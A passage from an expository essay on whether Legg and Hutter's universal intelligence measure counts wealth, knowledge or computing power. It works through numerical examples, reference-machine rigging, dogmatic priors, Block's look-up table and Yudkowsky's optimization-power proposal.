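Anna's contribution is (1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4)/1024, and Ben's is (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1)/1024. We didn't need to know who is rich to work these out. If Anna and Ben exchanged fortunes, every number in the table would stay the same.

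Ben actually starts rich and can expect a reward of 0.5. Anna starts poor and can expect only 0.4, although her contribution to the score is more than twice as large as his. In these worlds, starting rich adds 0.4 to either person's expected reward, while Anna's extra skill adds 0.3 whether she starts rich or poor. Money is therefore the bigger advantage, but it has no effect on the ranking.

Half of the table describes lives that nobody leads, as Legg and Hutter intend. Anna gets credit for what she would do with a fortune she may never have, and Ben loses credit for how badly he would cope with poverty. On their account, intelligence is the ability to deal with a range of possibilities that nobody can wholly anticipate, rather than with a fully known environment. A fair test of that ability has to include situations that the agent doesn't happen to be in.

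The score does count skill with money. Suppose Dora manages a fortune brilliantly but never learns to earn one, so she gets 0.9 from a rich start and 0.1 from a poor one. Emil does moderately well from both, getting 0.5 and 0.4. Dora's contribution is 1.1/1024, which is less than Emil's 1.3/1024. If we swapped the weights of the rich and poor starts, Dora would lead with 1.9/1024 to Emil's 1.4/1024. How much Dora's talent adds to her score depends on the weight of the worlds with money in them, but whether Dora herself has any money still makes no difference.

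### Scoring from the present history

It is easy to define a measure that does count money. Instead of starting every agent from the empty history, we can start from the history it actually has. Let h stand for everything that the agent and its environment have exchanged up to now. Then

V(π, μ | h) = the expected total of all rewards after h, if the agent goes on following π in μ

For the policy that buys a lottery ticket, this is 0.1008 before the draw. After the draw it is 0.9 for a winner and 0.1 for a loser.

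If we know which environment the agent is in, this one number is enough. Usually we don't know, and several environments are consistent with what the agent has seen. We then give each environment a new weight, which depends on how simple it is and how well it explains the history:

w(μ | h) is proportional to 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(h)

Here μ(h) is the probability that μ would have produced the perceptions in h, given the actions in h. We scale the new weights so that they add up to 1. The present-history score is the sum of w(μ | h) · V(π, μ | h) over all environments.

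In Legg and Hutter's paper, AIXI, the highest-scoring agent, maximises this quantity with every action, but the paper doesn't use it as a measure of intelligence. If the history h is empty, every environment keeps its original weight apart from the scaling, so the present-history score ranks agents exactly as Υ does. The two measures can rank agents differently only after something has happened to the agent. Υ therefore keeps money out of the score by starting from the empty history.

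To apply this to Anna and Ben, suppose the first perception in both worlds is a bank statement, which comes with no reward. Ben's statement shows a billion dollars. The rich-start world produces this statement with probability 1 and the poor-start world with probability 0, so if we consider only these two worlds, the rich-start world gets all the weight. Anna's statement shows an empty account, so all her weight goes to the poor-start world.

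| Policy and bank statement | Contribution to Υ from both worlds | Present-history score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna's policy, a billion dollars | 1.6/1024 | 0.8 |
| Ben's policy, a billion dollars | 0.7/1024 | 0.5 |
| Anna's policy, nothing | 1.6/1024 | 0.4 |
| Ben's policy, nothing | 0.7/1024 | 0.1 |

Anna is actually in the third row and Ben in the second, so the present-history score ranks Ben above Anna, while Υ ranks Anna above Ben. When the statements are the same, Anna's policy scores higher on both measures. The rankings differ because the present-history score adds the effect of the money to the effect of the policy, and in these worlds the money has the larger effect.

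The present-history score counts money only to the extent that the agent's history is evidence of it. Suppose that in the poor-start world the bank mistakenly prints a billion on Ben's statement one time in ten, and that the mistake doesn't affect anything afterwards. Ben's statement now fits both worlds. The rich-start world gets a weight proportional to 1 × 1 and the poor-start world a weight proportional to 2 × 0.1, which scale to 5/6 and 1/6. Ben's present-history score falls to about 0.43, still above Anna's 0.4. If the bank made this mistake more than one time in six, he would drop below her, even if his billion was real. An heir who hasn't yet heard about an inheritance gets credit only for the small chance, given their history, that they have one. To count money that the agent doesn't know about, we have to use the actual environment instead of the weighted sum.

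The present-history score also rises when the agent is paid and falls when it is robbed. That would be odd for a measure of intelligence but is reasonable for a measure of what the agent can currently achieve. The score is also flawed because total reward is limited. An agent that has already collected 0.9 can collect at most 0.1 more, however rich it is, so we would have to rescale the remaining rewards to compare an old agent with a young one.

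### Which claims are about the present history

MichaelA's claim about the billion dollars is true of the present-history score. This score is calculated from a history in which someone has just received a billion dollars, across the many worlds where that could have happened, with different jobs, countries and dates. In most of them, the person can expect to achieve more than before. The claim is false of Υ, which includes no such history. Each side was right about one of the two measures, and the phrase "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" fits both.

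The same is true of political power. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* includes the suggestion that Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world. That suggestion is about what he can achieve from his current position, in an office he already holds. One reader argues in a comment under the essay that the real concern about AI is high intelligence combined with agency, access and resources. This is also about the present history, because it concerns what a system could do with what it already has.

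Chess players distinguish between how good a player is and how good the player's position is. A beginner who is a queen and two rooks ahead of a grandmaster may well be winning, but is still the weaker player. The assessment of a position depends on the pieces still on the board, while playing strength depends on results over many games that start with equal pieces. A bank deciding whether to lend to someone also assesses the person's position, including savings and property. An examiner wants to measure something closer to playing strength, and so gives every candidate the same paper and the same amount of time.

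Some definitions of intelligence leave it unclear whether a person's existing advantages count. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, whom Legg and Hutter quote, defines "successful intelligence" as a person's skill in achieving whatever they want to attain in life within their sociocultural context. This might be good grades for one person and a career in basketball or acting for another. If we judge it by what people attain, someone who inherits a theatre has an advantage as an actor, and we are scoring from the present history. Judging it by skill requires asking how others would have done with the same inheritance. The word "skill" suggests this second reading. Legg and Hutter's own sentence, which they drew from Sternberg's definition and nine others, uses "ability", which doesn't suggest either reading.

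Elsewhere in the paper, though, Legg and Hutter make it fairly clear that they wouldn't accept actual success as a measure of intelligence. Discussing how to test animals, they remark that if we went by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. To exclude the billion dollars, we have to restrict "ability" in their sentence in a similar way. In the formula, an agent's ability is the expected reward of its policy if it started afresh in each environment, with only the possessions that the environment gives every agent at the start.

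## Choosing the prior and seeing what it lets into the score

The proof that two agents with the same policy have the same score works for any prior, so money would not count even without the universal prior. The commenter who defended the measure gave that prior as the reason money doesn't count, saying that under it an agent brings only its reasoning to each environment. The universal prior has some other effect on the score, which depends partly on the choice of reference machine.

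### Common weights and universal weights

Suppose we give each environment μ a weight w(μ) and score an agent by the sum of w(μ) · V(π, μ). If the weights are the same for every agent, the score depends only on the agent's policy. This holds even for weights that are neither universal nor sensible. For example, we could put all of the weight on the rich-start world, where every agent begins with a billion dollars. Anna would then score 0.8 and Ben 0.5, whichever of them is actually rich, because both start the test with the same amount of money.

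Wealth affects the score only if the weights differ from agent to agent. If we put Ben's weight on the rich-start world because he is rich, and Anna's on the poor-start world because she is poor, Ben scores 0.5 and Anna 0.4. These are the same scores they got when we scored them from their present histories.

The universal prior gives some weight to every computable environment, so a policy can't rely on any particular starting situation or fact. Suppose Carla, who caught the train because she had memorised the street plan, follows that same plan in her own city and in three others with different layouts. She earns 1 in her own city and 0 in the others. Anna, who studies the map when she arrives, earns 0.8 in all four. Carla scores higher, by 1 to 0.8, if all the weight is on her city, but Anna scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.25, if the four cities have equal weight.

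Carla overtakes Anna only if Carla's city has more than 80% of the four cities' combined weight. This could happen under the universal prior, for example if her city has a very regular plan. A city that takes three bits fewer to describe than each of the others has 8/11 of the weight, about 73%, and one that takes four bits fewer has 16/19, about 84%. But the full sum contains infinitely many cities, and a policy fitted to one of them earns little reward in the others, so policies that learn usually do better.

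The commenter's claim is slightly too strong, because an agent brings its whole policy to each environment, including any built-in knowledge. Carla, for example, brings her street plan to every environment, though it rarely helps her.

To reward learning, the weight must be spread unevenly as well as widely. Suppose a player guesses three binary digits, one at a time, and all eight possible sequences have equal weight. After seeing 0 and 0, the player knows that the sequence is 000 or 001. These have equal weight, so the third guess is right half the time, whatever the player does. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proves a general version for finite environments that never return to an earlier state. If all such environments of the same size have equal weight, every agent scores the average of the possible rewards, so the score reflects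 neither wealth nor intelligence. The universal prior avoids this by giving more weight to simple worlds, where an agent can learn about the future from the past.

### Updating the prior on facts about our world

One could object that the universal prior includes too many worlds. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the measure tests agents on all possible programs, even those we know to be inconsistent with our universe. Its author thinks this might be acceptable for an agent that plays arbitrary games on a computer, but would update the prior on data from our universe to find out how powerful an agent will be here. The new weights have the same form as those in the present-history score, with the data, D, in place of the agent's own history.

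If D is the same for every agent, all agents still share the same weights, so individual wealth makes no difference. This holds even if D contains a list of the world's billionaires that includes Ben. The list raises the weight of worlds in which Ben is rich, but the tester still has to decide whose place the agent takes in those worlds. Every agent gets Ben's money if they all take his place, and each has the same chance of getting it if the tester picks the place at random. Individual wealth makes a difference only if the tester puts Ben's policy in Ben's place and Anna's in Anna's, and then each agent's weights depend on its own history.

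Either way, the update rewards agents more for being suited to our world. Suppose D includes street photographs that raise the share of Carla's city to 90%. Carla now beats Anna by 0.9 to 0.8, although neither of them has changed. A reply under the post objects that the agent is supposed to update on the data by itself. Under Υ, an agent gets credit for working out what sort of world it is in. With an updated prior, the tester has already done some of this work, and an agent that contains the answer from the start gains most. The tester could reduce this advantage by showing D to every agent before the test, so that Anna can study the photographs too.

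Another reply cites the AI researcher Goertzel, who defines "pragmatic general intelligence" relative to a chosen prior over goals and environments. This makes the choice of prior explicit but leaves open which one to choose, which probably depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how powerful an agent will be, as the post puts it, has good reason to include the agent's own history, while someone comparing intelligence has good reason to leave it out.

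### How far a change of machine can alter the weights

Someone has to choose the reference machine, even without any data. An environment's complexity can differ between two machines, because a program that is short on one may be long on the other. If a c-bit translator lets the second machine run programs written for the first, we can put it in front of any such program, so no environment is more than c bits more complex on the second machine than on the first. If c is large enough to cover translation in both directions, the two complexities differ by at most c bits for every environment, a result called the *invariance theorem*.

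Each bit halves a weight, so a change of machine multiplies or divides a weight by at most 2ᶜ. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a bound of 4ᶜ for weights scaled to add up to 1, because the scaling can contribute another factor of 2ᶜ. For a ten-bit translator, the two bounds are 1,024 and about a million.

In prediction, changing the machine does limited harm. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall that a predictor using the universal prior makes only a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence, and that changing the machine changes this number only by a constant. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, but an agent that never opens the second of two doors doesn't find out what was behind it. A prior under which opening that door looks like a bad choice can keep the agent from ever opening it. Leike and Hutter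 show that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

Changing the length of one world's description by a single bit can change the ranking of agents. When the rich-start world took 10 bits and the poor-start world 9, Dora, who manages a fortune well but can't earn one, scored 1.1/1024 and the all-rounder Emil scored 1.3/1024. If both worlds take 9 bits on another machine, Dora leads by 2.0/1024 to 1.8/1024.

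The theorem guarantees that an agent stays ahead of another only if its lead is very large, and leads that large may not exist. A change of machine multiplies or divides every score by at most 2ᶜ, so an agent must score more than 4ᶜ times as much as another to be sure of staying ahead. With a ten-bit translator, that is more than a million times as much. But one environment gives the full reward in the first cycle, whatever the agent does. If its program takes 15 bits (an invented figure), every agent scores at least 1/32,768. No agent can score more than 1, so no agent can score more than 32,768 times as much as another, and in this case the theorem doesn't guarantee any agent's lead.

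### Machines rigged for one world or one policy

Hibbard shows how to build a machine that gives half of the weight to any environment we like. If we pick chess, the one-bit program "1" specifies chess on the new machine. A program that starts with one to nine 0s and then a 1 never finishes. If a program starts with ten 0s, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary program, so the machine is still universal. Chess now has a complexity of one bit and a weight of 1/2. Every other environment needs ten extra bits, so together they weigh at most 1/1024.

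Legg and Hutter ranked the chess computer Deep Blue below an agent that keeps a simple table of past rewards. But if Deep Blue gets 0.9 in the chess environment and the simple agent gets 0.1, Deep Blue scores about 0.45 on Hibbard's machine and the simple agent about 0.05. Adding more 0s makes all the other environments count for as little as we like.

Hibbard concludes that the measure needs a restriction on the machines. He would describe environments in an ordinary programming language, with a lower and an upper limit on program length. The lower limit excludes the very short programs that could dominate the score. In the conference version of the paper, he proposes to base the universal machine itself on such a language, including numerical operations to make worlds similar to the physical one easier to write. These restrictions would prevent the crudest rigging, but someone would still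 have to choose the language. A language with a standard library for bank accounts would shorten the programs for worlds with money, so skill with money would count for more.

Leike and Hutter work out how far the choice of machine can lower or raise a policy's score. Their version of the score uses discounting, keeps every value between 0 and 1, and covers a slightly wider class of environments. They accept any set of weights as a universal prior if every environment's weight is positive, the weights add up to at most 1, and a program can approximate them from below. They can therefore shrink all the weights of an existing prior and give the freed weight to an environment they design.

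A new prior can lower AIXI's score by giving weight to an environment that punishes its first action. In this environment, the first action that AIXI takes when it uses the original prior leads to no reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If the environment gets 99% of the weight and the original prior gets 1%, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent certain to start with a different action scores at least 0.99. Any other positive number can replace the 1%. The construction uses only AIXI's first action, so it works against any policy that always starts with the same action.

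Raising the score of a policy π requires π to be computable. Leike and Hutter design an environment that behaves like the original mixture of all environments while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. This environment again gets about 99% of the total weight. While the agent follows π, it sees exactly what it would expect under the original prior, so it never gets evidence against this environment. If it departs from π, it can expect a reward of at most about 0.01 from the remaining environments. Following π is therefore the only optimal choice whenever π's expected future reward under the original prior exceeds 0.01.

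Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. If we replace the 1% with a small enough number, π's score gets as close as we like to the highest score on that machine, even if π is the policy of doing nothing. That highest score may be low, though, because π earns no more in the new environment than it would have under the original prior.

If AIXI uses a dogmatic prior, it follows the policy too. If the policy is bad enough, AIXI's score on an ordinary machine comes as close as we like to the lowest possible. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the policy predicts only a third of binary digits correctly. AIXI with the matching prior also gets a third right, which is worse than random guessing.

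If rewards count only for the first m cycles, another machine gives every policy the same score. Each program on this machine begins with m arbitrary bits, which scramble the agent's first m actions before they reach the environment. With two possible actions, for example, a 1 swaps them and a 0 leaves them unchanged. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so the environment receives random actions whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter describe this machine as unnatural, because its shortest program is longer than m bits and it works for only one lifetime m.

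### The search for a natural machine

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could affect the ranking of agents. Hibbard reports that they discussed limiting the machine's complexity. This would exclude the machine rigged for chess, which has to contain a description of chess to produce it from a one-bit program. The limit would probably do less to exclude machines rigged for very simple worlds or policies. It would also leave many equally simple machines to choose from, and a one-bit difference between two of them can reverse a ranking.

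We could also limit the length of the translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on these lengths for their own machines. Running ordinary programs on a dogmatic machine takes at most 7 extra bits if the threshold is 0.01. Translating in the other direction takes about as many bits as describing the standard machine, the favoured policy and the threshold together. Tightening this limit would therefore exclude machines that favour complicated policies before one that favours doing nothing. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the standard machine.

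The physicist Markus Müller tried in 2010 to do without a standard machine. As Leike and Hutter describe his attempt, he assigned a probability to one machine simulating another, based on the length of the translator. He then looked for a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities for the machines that this process would leave unchanged. Natural machines would presumably have had high probabilities, but no stationary distribution exists.

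Alexander and Pedersen describe symmetric machines for the case where rewards can be negative. Such a machine can't give chess a large weight without giving the same weight to reverse chess, where losing brings the reward. Deep Blue would play to win at both, so its gains at one would cancel its losses at the other. An agent that learned from its rewards would lose on purpose at reverse chess and score higher. But a symmetric machine could still give nearly all of the weight to these two games.

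Two papers from 2026 approach the problem through prediction. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out that we can describe any prior as a preference for simplicity, since we can always invent a code with short names for whatever the prior makes likely. They therefore replace absolute simplicity with accessibility from an *information vantage point*, which means all the information an observer already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but its title is enough to specify it for a reader who knows the play by heart. In their formal version, a fixed universal machine can look things up in a store of the observer's information. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains additional information about the data.

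This result concerns prediction, and turning it into a measure of intelligence would take further work. Whether that measure counted money would depend on whose vantage point we used. If we scored all agents from one vantage point, such as the examiner's, they would all share the same weights, and wealth would not affect the scores. If we scored each agent from its own, Ben's information would include his bank statement. Worlds in which he starts rich would then have short descriptions and so get more weight, and his wealth would raise his score.

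Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, averages over all universal machines instead of choosing one, and adjusts each machine's weight as data come in. He proves that the average is equivalent to the prior of some single universal machine, and that updating on data amounts to switching to a machine that predicts the data better. Updating the prior on facts about our world is therefore much the same as choosing a different reference machine. The average still depends on the initial weights, as Young acknowledges, so someone has to choose those instead.

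### Whether simple worlds deserve more weight

These proposals mostly keep the preference for worlds with short descriptions and differ over how to measure the length. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to the preference itself. They welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to relate intelligence to the quality of decisions in a wide range of environments, but they don't accept Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. They find the word "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely. They observe that simplicity and complexity coexist throughout the universe, as when elementary particles combine into molecules, planets and galaxies, or individuals form families, firms and nations.

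They object less to the razor in machine learning, where the arguments for simple models concern how much computation the models need and how well their predictions carry over to new data, and don't assume that the truth is simple. They also criticise the economist Milton Friedman, who advised scientists to choose among equally well-supported hypotheses partly by their simplicity. They say he never explained why scientists should choose a single hypothesis instead of making predictions under all the plausible ones. This criticism doesn't apply to Υ, which keeps every environment in the sum.

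The charge of vagueness is only partly fair, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once we have chosen a machine, though that choice is somewhat arbitrary. On the other charge, Hibbard gives Legg and Hutter a little support. He points out that there are infinitely many environments and the total weight is finite, so the weights must approach zero as complexity increases, whatever we believe about the world. This doesn't determine how fast the weights should fall, or which of the simpler environments should have the most weight. Hibbard thinks longer programs should arguably count for more, since the programs serve as questions for the agent and longer ones are harder.

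Dominitz and Manski prefer to start from decision theory, which begins without weights. Its first step is to discard every *dominated* option, meaning one that some alternative matches or beats in every possible environment and beats in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that this step discards nothing when all computable environments are considered, because whichever rival a policy is compared with, it does better in some environment. Dominitz and Manski accept that there is no single best way to choose among the remaining options. Ranking agents therefore requires a further rule, and anyone who rejects Occam's razor has to supply a different one. If that rule depends only on how well each policy does in each environment, it will leave wealth out too.

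### What rigging can do for the rich

Another response to the problem is to trust only the results that hold for every universal machine. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), algorithmic information theory already works this way, since its theorems are true regardless of the machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concedes that adopting the universal prior replaces an arbitrary choice of prior with an arbitrary choice of machine, and then proves a theorem that holds for all machines.

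By this standard, very little of the ranking of agents remains. If two policies act differently at some point that both can reach, each scores higher than the other in some environment. Hibbard's construction can give half the weight to either environment, so it can put either policy ahead. But two agents with the same policy have the same score on every machine, however much either owns.

We can see both facts by choosing a machine that favors the rich-start world. As in the chess example, the machine gives this world a weight of 1/2 and all the others a combined weight of at most 1/1024.

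| Policy | Contribution from the rich-start and poor-start worlds, original machine | Score on the rigged machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dora's (good with a fortune) | 1.1/1024 | about 0.45 |
| Emil's (fairly good with or without one) | 1.3/1024 | about 0.25 |

Dora scores 0.45 on the rigged machine and Emil scores 0.25 because her policy is suited to spending and investing a fortune. These scores would not change if she were penniless and he were a billionaire.

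Someone might try to rig a machine to favor Ben. If a program could reproduce his policy, the machine could give most of the weight to a world that rewards only doing what Ben would do, much like the world in the dogmatic prior. Ben would then score close to the maximum, but so would a penniless agent with the same policy.

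## Checking for knowledge, memory and computing power inside the agent

A penniless agent gets the same score as a billionaire who follows the same policy. The proof shows that an advantage can affect the score only if it changes the policy. Besides better reasoning, an agent's policy can change because it has facts built in, remembers more of its past or runs on a faster machine, so the proof doesn't show that the score measures reasoning alone.

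### How endowments enter the policy

Carla's memorised street plan is part of her policy because it affects which way she turns at a corner. Extra memory is part of an agent's policy for the same reason. Legg and Hutter enlarge a simple agent's table to cover its previous action, then remark that we could extend the table further into the past and get agents that score higher still.

Computing power can change a policy too. Suppose two machines run the same program, which looks for a factor of a number by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on until one divides it. In each cycle the environment shows a number and rewards the machine for giving a factor. One machine can try about 1,000 divisors before it has to answer, and the other about a million. A number that isn't prime always has a factor no larger than its square root, so the slower machine can find a factor of any non-prime number up to about a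 million, and the faster one up to about a trillion. The machines have the same knowledge, but they give different answers to some twelve-digit numbers, and the faster one gets more reward.

A faster processor raises the Legg-Hutter score only if the agent would otherwise have to act before it had finished computing. The formula counts interaction cycles rather than seconds, and an environment waits as long as necessary for the next action. Without a deadline, the same program on a slower machine would eventually give all the same answers, so it would have the same policy and the same score. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) instead measures performance over a fixed period, so the score depends on the algorithm and the hardware together. A program on slow hardware completes fewer tasks in that period and scores lower.

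Social skills can also be part of a policy, so charm that consists of knowing what to say would count towards the score. In the comments under *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, the commenter who defended the measure agreed that one algorithm might be more "charismatic" than another because it has hard-coded social skills or learns them easily, but thought it made no sense to call an algorithm physically stronger.

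An endowment can change an agent's policy without improving it. The agent may gain in some environments and lose in others, and the gains and losses could even cancel exactly.

### Scoring an agent that has already learned

Υ starts every agent from an empty history, which suits a newly built program better than an adult with forty years of memories. To score an experienced agent, let h₀ stand for its history so far. We define a new policy:

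π′(a | h) = π(a | h₀h)

The agent π′ responds to any new history h as the original agent would respond to h₀ followed by h. We then calculate Υ(π′) as usual, with every environment starting from its beginning and keeping its weight. The agent keeps whatever it remembers of h₀ but loses its bank account, tools and friends, because they were part of the old environment.

Suppose the coin player who counts heads has played a hundred rounds with coins that land heads 80% of the time, and has won about sixty dollars. He switches his guess from 1 to 2 once clearly more than two thirds of the coins have landed heads. We now move him to the version of the game that pays 1/2 for a correct first guess, 1/4 for a correct second guess and so on, so only the first few guesses matter much. He no longer has the sixty dollars, but he still has his count of heads, so he guesses 2 straight away.

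| Coin player | Value, fair coins | Value, 80% coins | Total, equal weights | Total, fair coins weighted double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the hundred rounds | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 1.32 |
| After the hundred rounds | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.14 |

(If the new coins are fair, the share of heads in his count takes about 80 rounds to fall to two thirds. By then almost no reward is left.)

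With equal weights, the player's experience raises his total. But a world with fair coins probably has a shorter program than one with a bias of exactly 80%. If the program is one bit shorter, the fair-coin world has twice the weight, and the same experience lowers his total. His memories affect the total in both cases, but his sixty dollars don't. Under the present-history score, he would keep the money, but fair coins would also lose nearly all their weight, because a hundred rounds with 80% heads are strong evidence against them.

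In a practical test, the tester has to restore the agent's memory before each environment. Legg and Hutter point out that if a test runs through the environments from the shortest program to the longest, an agent that remembers the earlier ones could cheat by learning the order. A new agent would start each environment with an empty memory, and an experienced one with a copy of its memory saved before the test. Testers can't restore a person's memory, and Legg and Hutter ask only that a good human test be repeatable, so that people don't do much better when they retake it soon afterwards.

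### What a password is worth

Suppose Ben's billion dollars are in a bank account that opens to anyone who types the right 40 binary digits on the first attempt. The password can add to his score because it is in Ben's memory, but the money can't because the account is in the world outside him.

Knowing the password adds very little to Ben's score. Suppose that describing the bank without the password takes 20 bits (an invented figure). The password is random, so probably no program for it is much shorter than its 40 digits, and the whole environment takes about 60 bits. Its weight is 2⁻⁶⁰, which is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times smaller than the weight of a 20-bit environment. If opening the account brings the full reward of 1, knowing the password adds 2⁻⁶⁰ to Ben's score.

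Someone who types digits at random gains about as much as Ben does. There are 2⁴⁰ banks like Ben's, one for each password, and nearly all of them have a weight of about 2⁻⁶⁰. The random typist has a chance of 2⁻⁴⁰ in each, so the total gain is about 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰. In the formula, Ben's knowledge is just a habit of typing certain digits, which is right in one bank and wrong in the others. A habit of typing forty zeros would count for far more. Forty zeros are easy to describe, so the bank with that password might take only 30 bits to describe, which would give it about a billion times the weight of Ben's.

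A bank could also choose its password by tossing coins. Its program would not need to contain the 40 digits, so its weight would return to about 2⁻²⁰. But Ben's digits would be right only once in 2⁴⁰ tries, so he would again gain 2⁻⁶⁰. In a world that shows every agent the password first, Ben would have no advantage.

Knowing how to add raises the score much more, because a short rule covers an unlimited number of sums. Suppose an environment with a 25-bit program sets a thousand random sums and gives a reward of 1/1000 for each right answer. An agent with addition built in gets a total of 1. An agent that has to learn the rule from its rewards might get 0.6, so building in the rule adds 0.4 × 2⁻²⁵ to the score. This is about 14 billion times as much as Ben's password adds, and the rule would also help in many other worlds where quantities matter. The rule may well take more bits to write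 down than the password, but its effect on the score depends on the weight of the worlds where it helps, and many of those are simple and so have more weight.

The built-in rule also adds less if the agent would have learned well without it. An agent that needed only thirty sums to work out addition would gain at most 0.03 × 2⁻²⁵ from the rule.

### The presidents' dates

We can estimate how much MichaelA's example of factual knowledge, the birth and death dates of US presidents, adds to the score. There are about 85 such dates. Specifying one day out of three centuries takes about 17 bits, so the whole list takes at most about 1,400. Each extra bit in a world's program halves that world's weight. A quiz on George Washington's birthday alone needs only 17 bits, which lower its weight by a factor of about 130,000. If a world's program has to spell out the whole list, its weight falls by a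 factor of up to about 2^1,400. A program that generated the whole of American history would also produce the dates, but it would have to be extremely long.

Knowing the presidents' dates adds almost nothing to an agent's measured intelligence, and owning a billion dollars adds nothing at all. The dates would add more if the tester updated the prior on facts about our world, because worlds with these presidents would then have a larger share of the weight.

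Counting such knowledge as intelligence is less odd than counting money. Legg and Hutter report that knowledge and working memory are two of the five areas in the modern Stanford-Binet intelligence test. Other tests try to leave knowledge out. In Raven's progressive matrices, for example, people look at a series of shapes and choose the shape that comes next in the pattern.

MichaelA suggests a principle that would justify treating knowledge and money differently. Intelligence helps an agent both to choose plans that suit its values and to carry them out, while wealth mainly helps it to carry them out. So knowledge and computing power would be parts of intelligence, even though some knowledge, such as the presidents' dates, rarely helps anyone choose a plan. Υ separates knowledge and computing power from money in much the same way, but for a different reason, since its formula doesn't distinguish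 between choosing a plan and carrying it out.

### A giant look-up table

In the extreme case, an agent could consist of nothing but stored answers. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that carries on any conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. It would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which, but it would seem to have no intelligence of its own.

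Legg and Hutter admit that Block's argument applies to their measure, as it does to any test of outward behaviour. They reply that an agent with a very high score must, by definition, cope well with many different environments. They don't mind how efficiently it does so, or whether it relies on a gigantic table of precomputed answers. They reply similarly to the researcher Ricardo Gudwin, who thinks that testing a system requires looking at its internal structure and algorithms as well as its behaviour.

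A finite table could in principle come as close as we like to the highest possible score. The table lists AIXI's action for every sequence of perceptions up to cycle n, and the agent can do anything after that. In each environment, the reward that AIXI can still expect after cycle n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Since the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1, the total loss shrinks towards zero too. With only two possible perceptions, a table for 100 cycles would have about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries. Each table exists as a mathematical object, but nobody has a method for filling in such tables, because no program can compute AIXI's actions in general.

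An agent that does no reasoning beyond finding the right entry in a table can score almost as highly as AIXI, which is a serious problem for the claim that Υ measures only reasoning. Whoever filled in the table may have done the reasoning earlier, but the formula doesn't include how an agent came to have its policy. Legg and Hutter can accept the table's high score because they set out to measure how well an agent works. Someone who wants intelligence to mean reasoning has to add something to the formula, and the usual suggestion is to account for the resources the agent uses.

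### Superfluous or wrong

Legg and Hutter call adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computing power are unavoidable, every real agent is already subject to them, and the definition doesn't need to mention them. If they are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computation. It would then be odd to say that machines using it weren't intelligent because they had too much computing power.

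Legg and Hutter also argue that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't think it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They do consider efficiency important, and say that one of the main goals of AI is to get the most intelligence per unit of computation. But they regard efficiency as a property of an intelligent system, not as part of the definition of intelligence.

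The rat example is persuasive against dividing intelligence by brain size, but the claim that limits are superfluous is less persuasive. Although every real agent's score already reflects its limits, two agents can have very different limits, and we can't tell from Υ whether the higher score comes from a better method or a bigger machine.

In *Optimization*, by contrast, Yudkowsky (2008) calls evolution stupid by human standards because it needed so much more time and material, even though it has produced butterflies, which human engineers can't yet build. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he adds that engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce far better designs than biology has.

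Υ can account for much of this example without dividing by anything. If each experiment takes at least one cycle, an agent that learns as slowly as evolution collects little reward in any environment that gives its rewards early. Legg and Hutter say more generally that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from data, so a fast learner is "data efficient" even though the measure ignores how much computation the agent uses. Block's machine, a table of precomputed answers, needs no experiments, so this penalty for slow learning doesn't apply to it.

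### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky proposes measuring intelligence as a process's *optimization power* divided by the resources it uses. Optimization power measures how small a target the process hits. To calculate it, we rank all possible outcomes by the process's preferences and find the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome it achieved. If the fraction is one in a million, the process has exerted about 20 bits of optimization power, because halving something 20 times leaves about a millionth of it.

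A commenter objected that if intelligence were the ability to shape the world, amputating a man's limbs would make him much less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man would lose optimization power. He defines intelligence as the efficient use of resources, in which he includes time, processors, memory, senses and the means of moving things. If we add money to this list, a billion dollars becomes one of the resources we divide optimization power by. Someone who spends a hundred times as much as a neighbour and achieves only twice as many bits of optimization is then less intelligent than the neighbour, whereas Υ would leave the money out of the calculation.

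Block's machine may exert a great deal of optimization power, but its memory would be larger than any physical object, so dividing by memory brings its intelligence score close to zero. Dividing by time similarly lowers the score of exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn. Another commenter had pointed out that exhaustive search usually scores highest when we ignore the resources it uses.

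In the comments, Legg objected to Yudkowsky's measurement of optimization power, not to the division. He argued that a tiny target in a gigantic space can be trivial to hit if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope towards the best point, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to hit. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gave the example of outputting ten million bits without ever changing from 0 to 1 or back. Only two of the 2 to the power of 10,000,000 possible outputs succeed, so the task takes 9,999,999 bits of optimization power, but a few lines of code can do it. Writing a pleasant song as a file of the same length takes less optimization power, because many more files would succeed, but it seems much harder.

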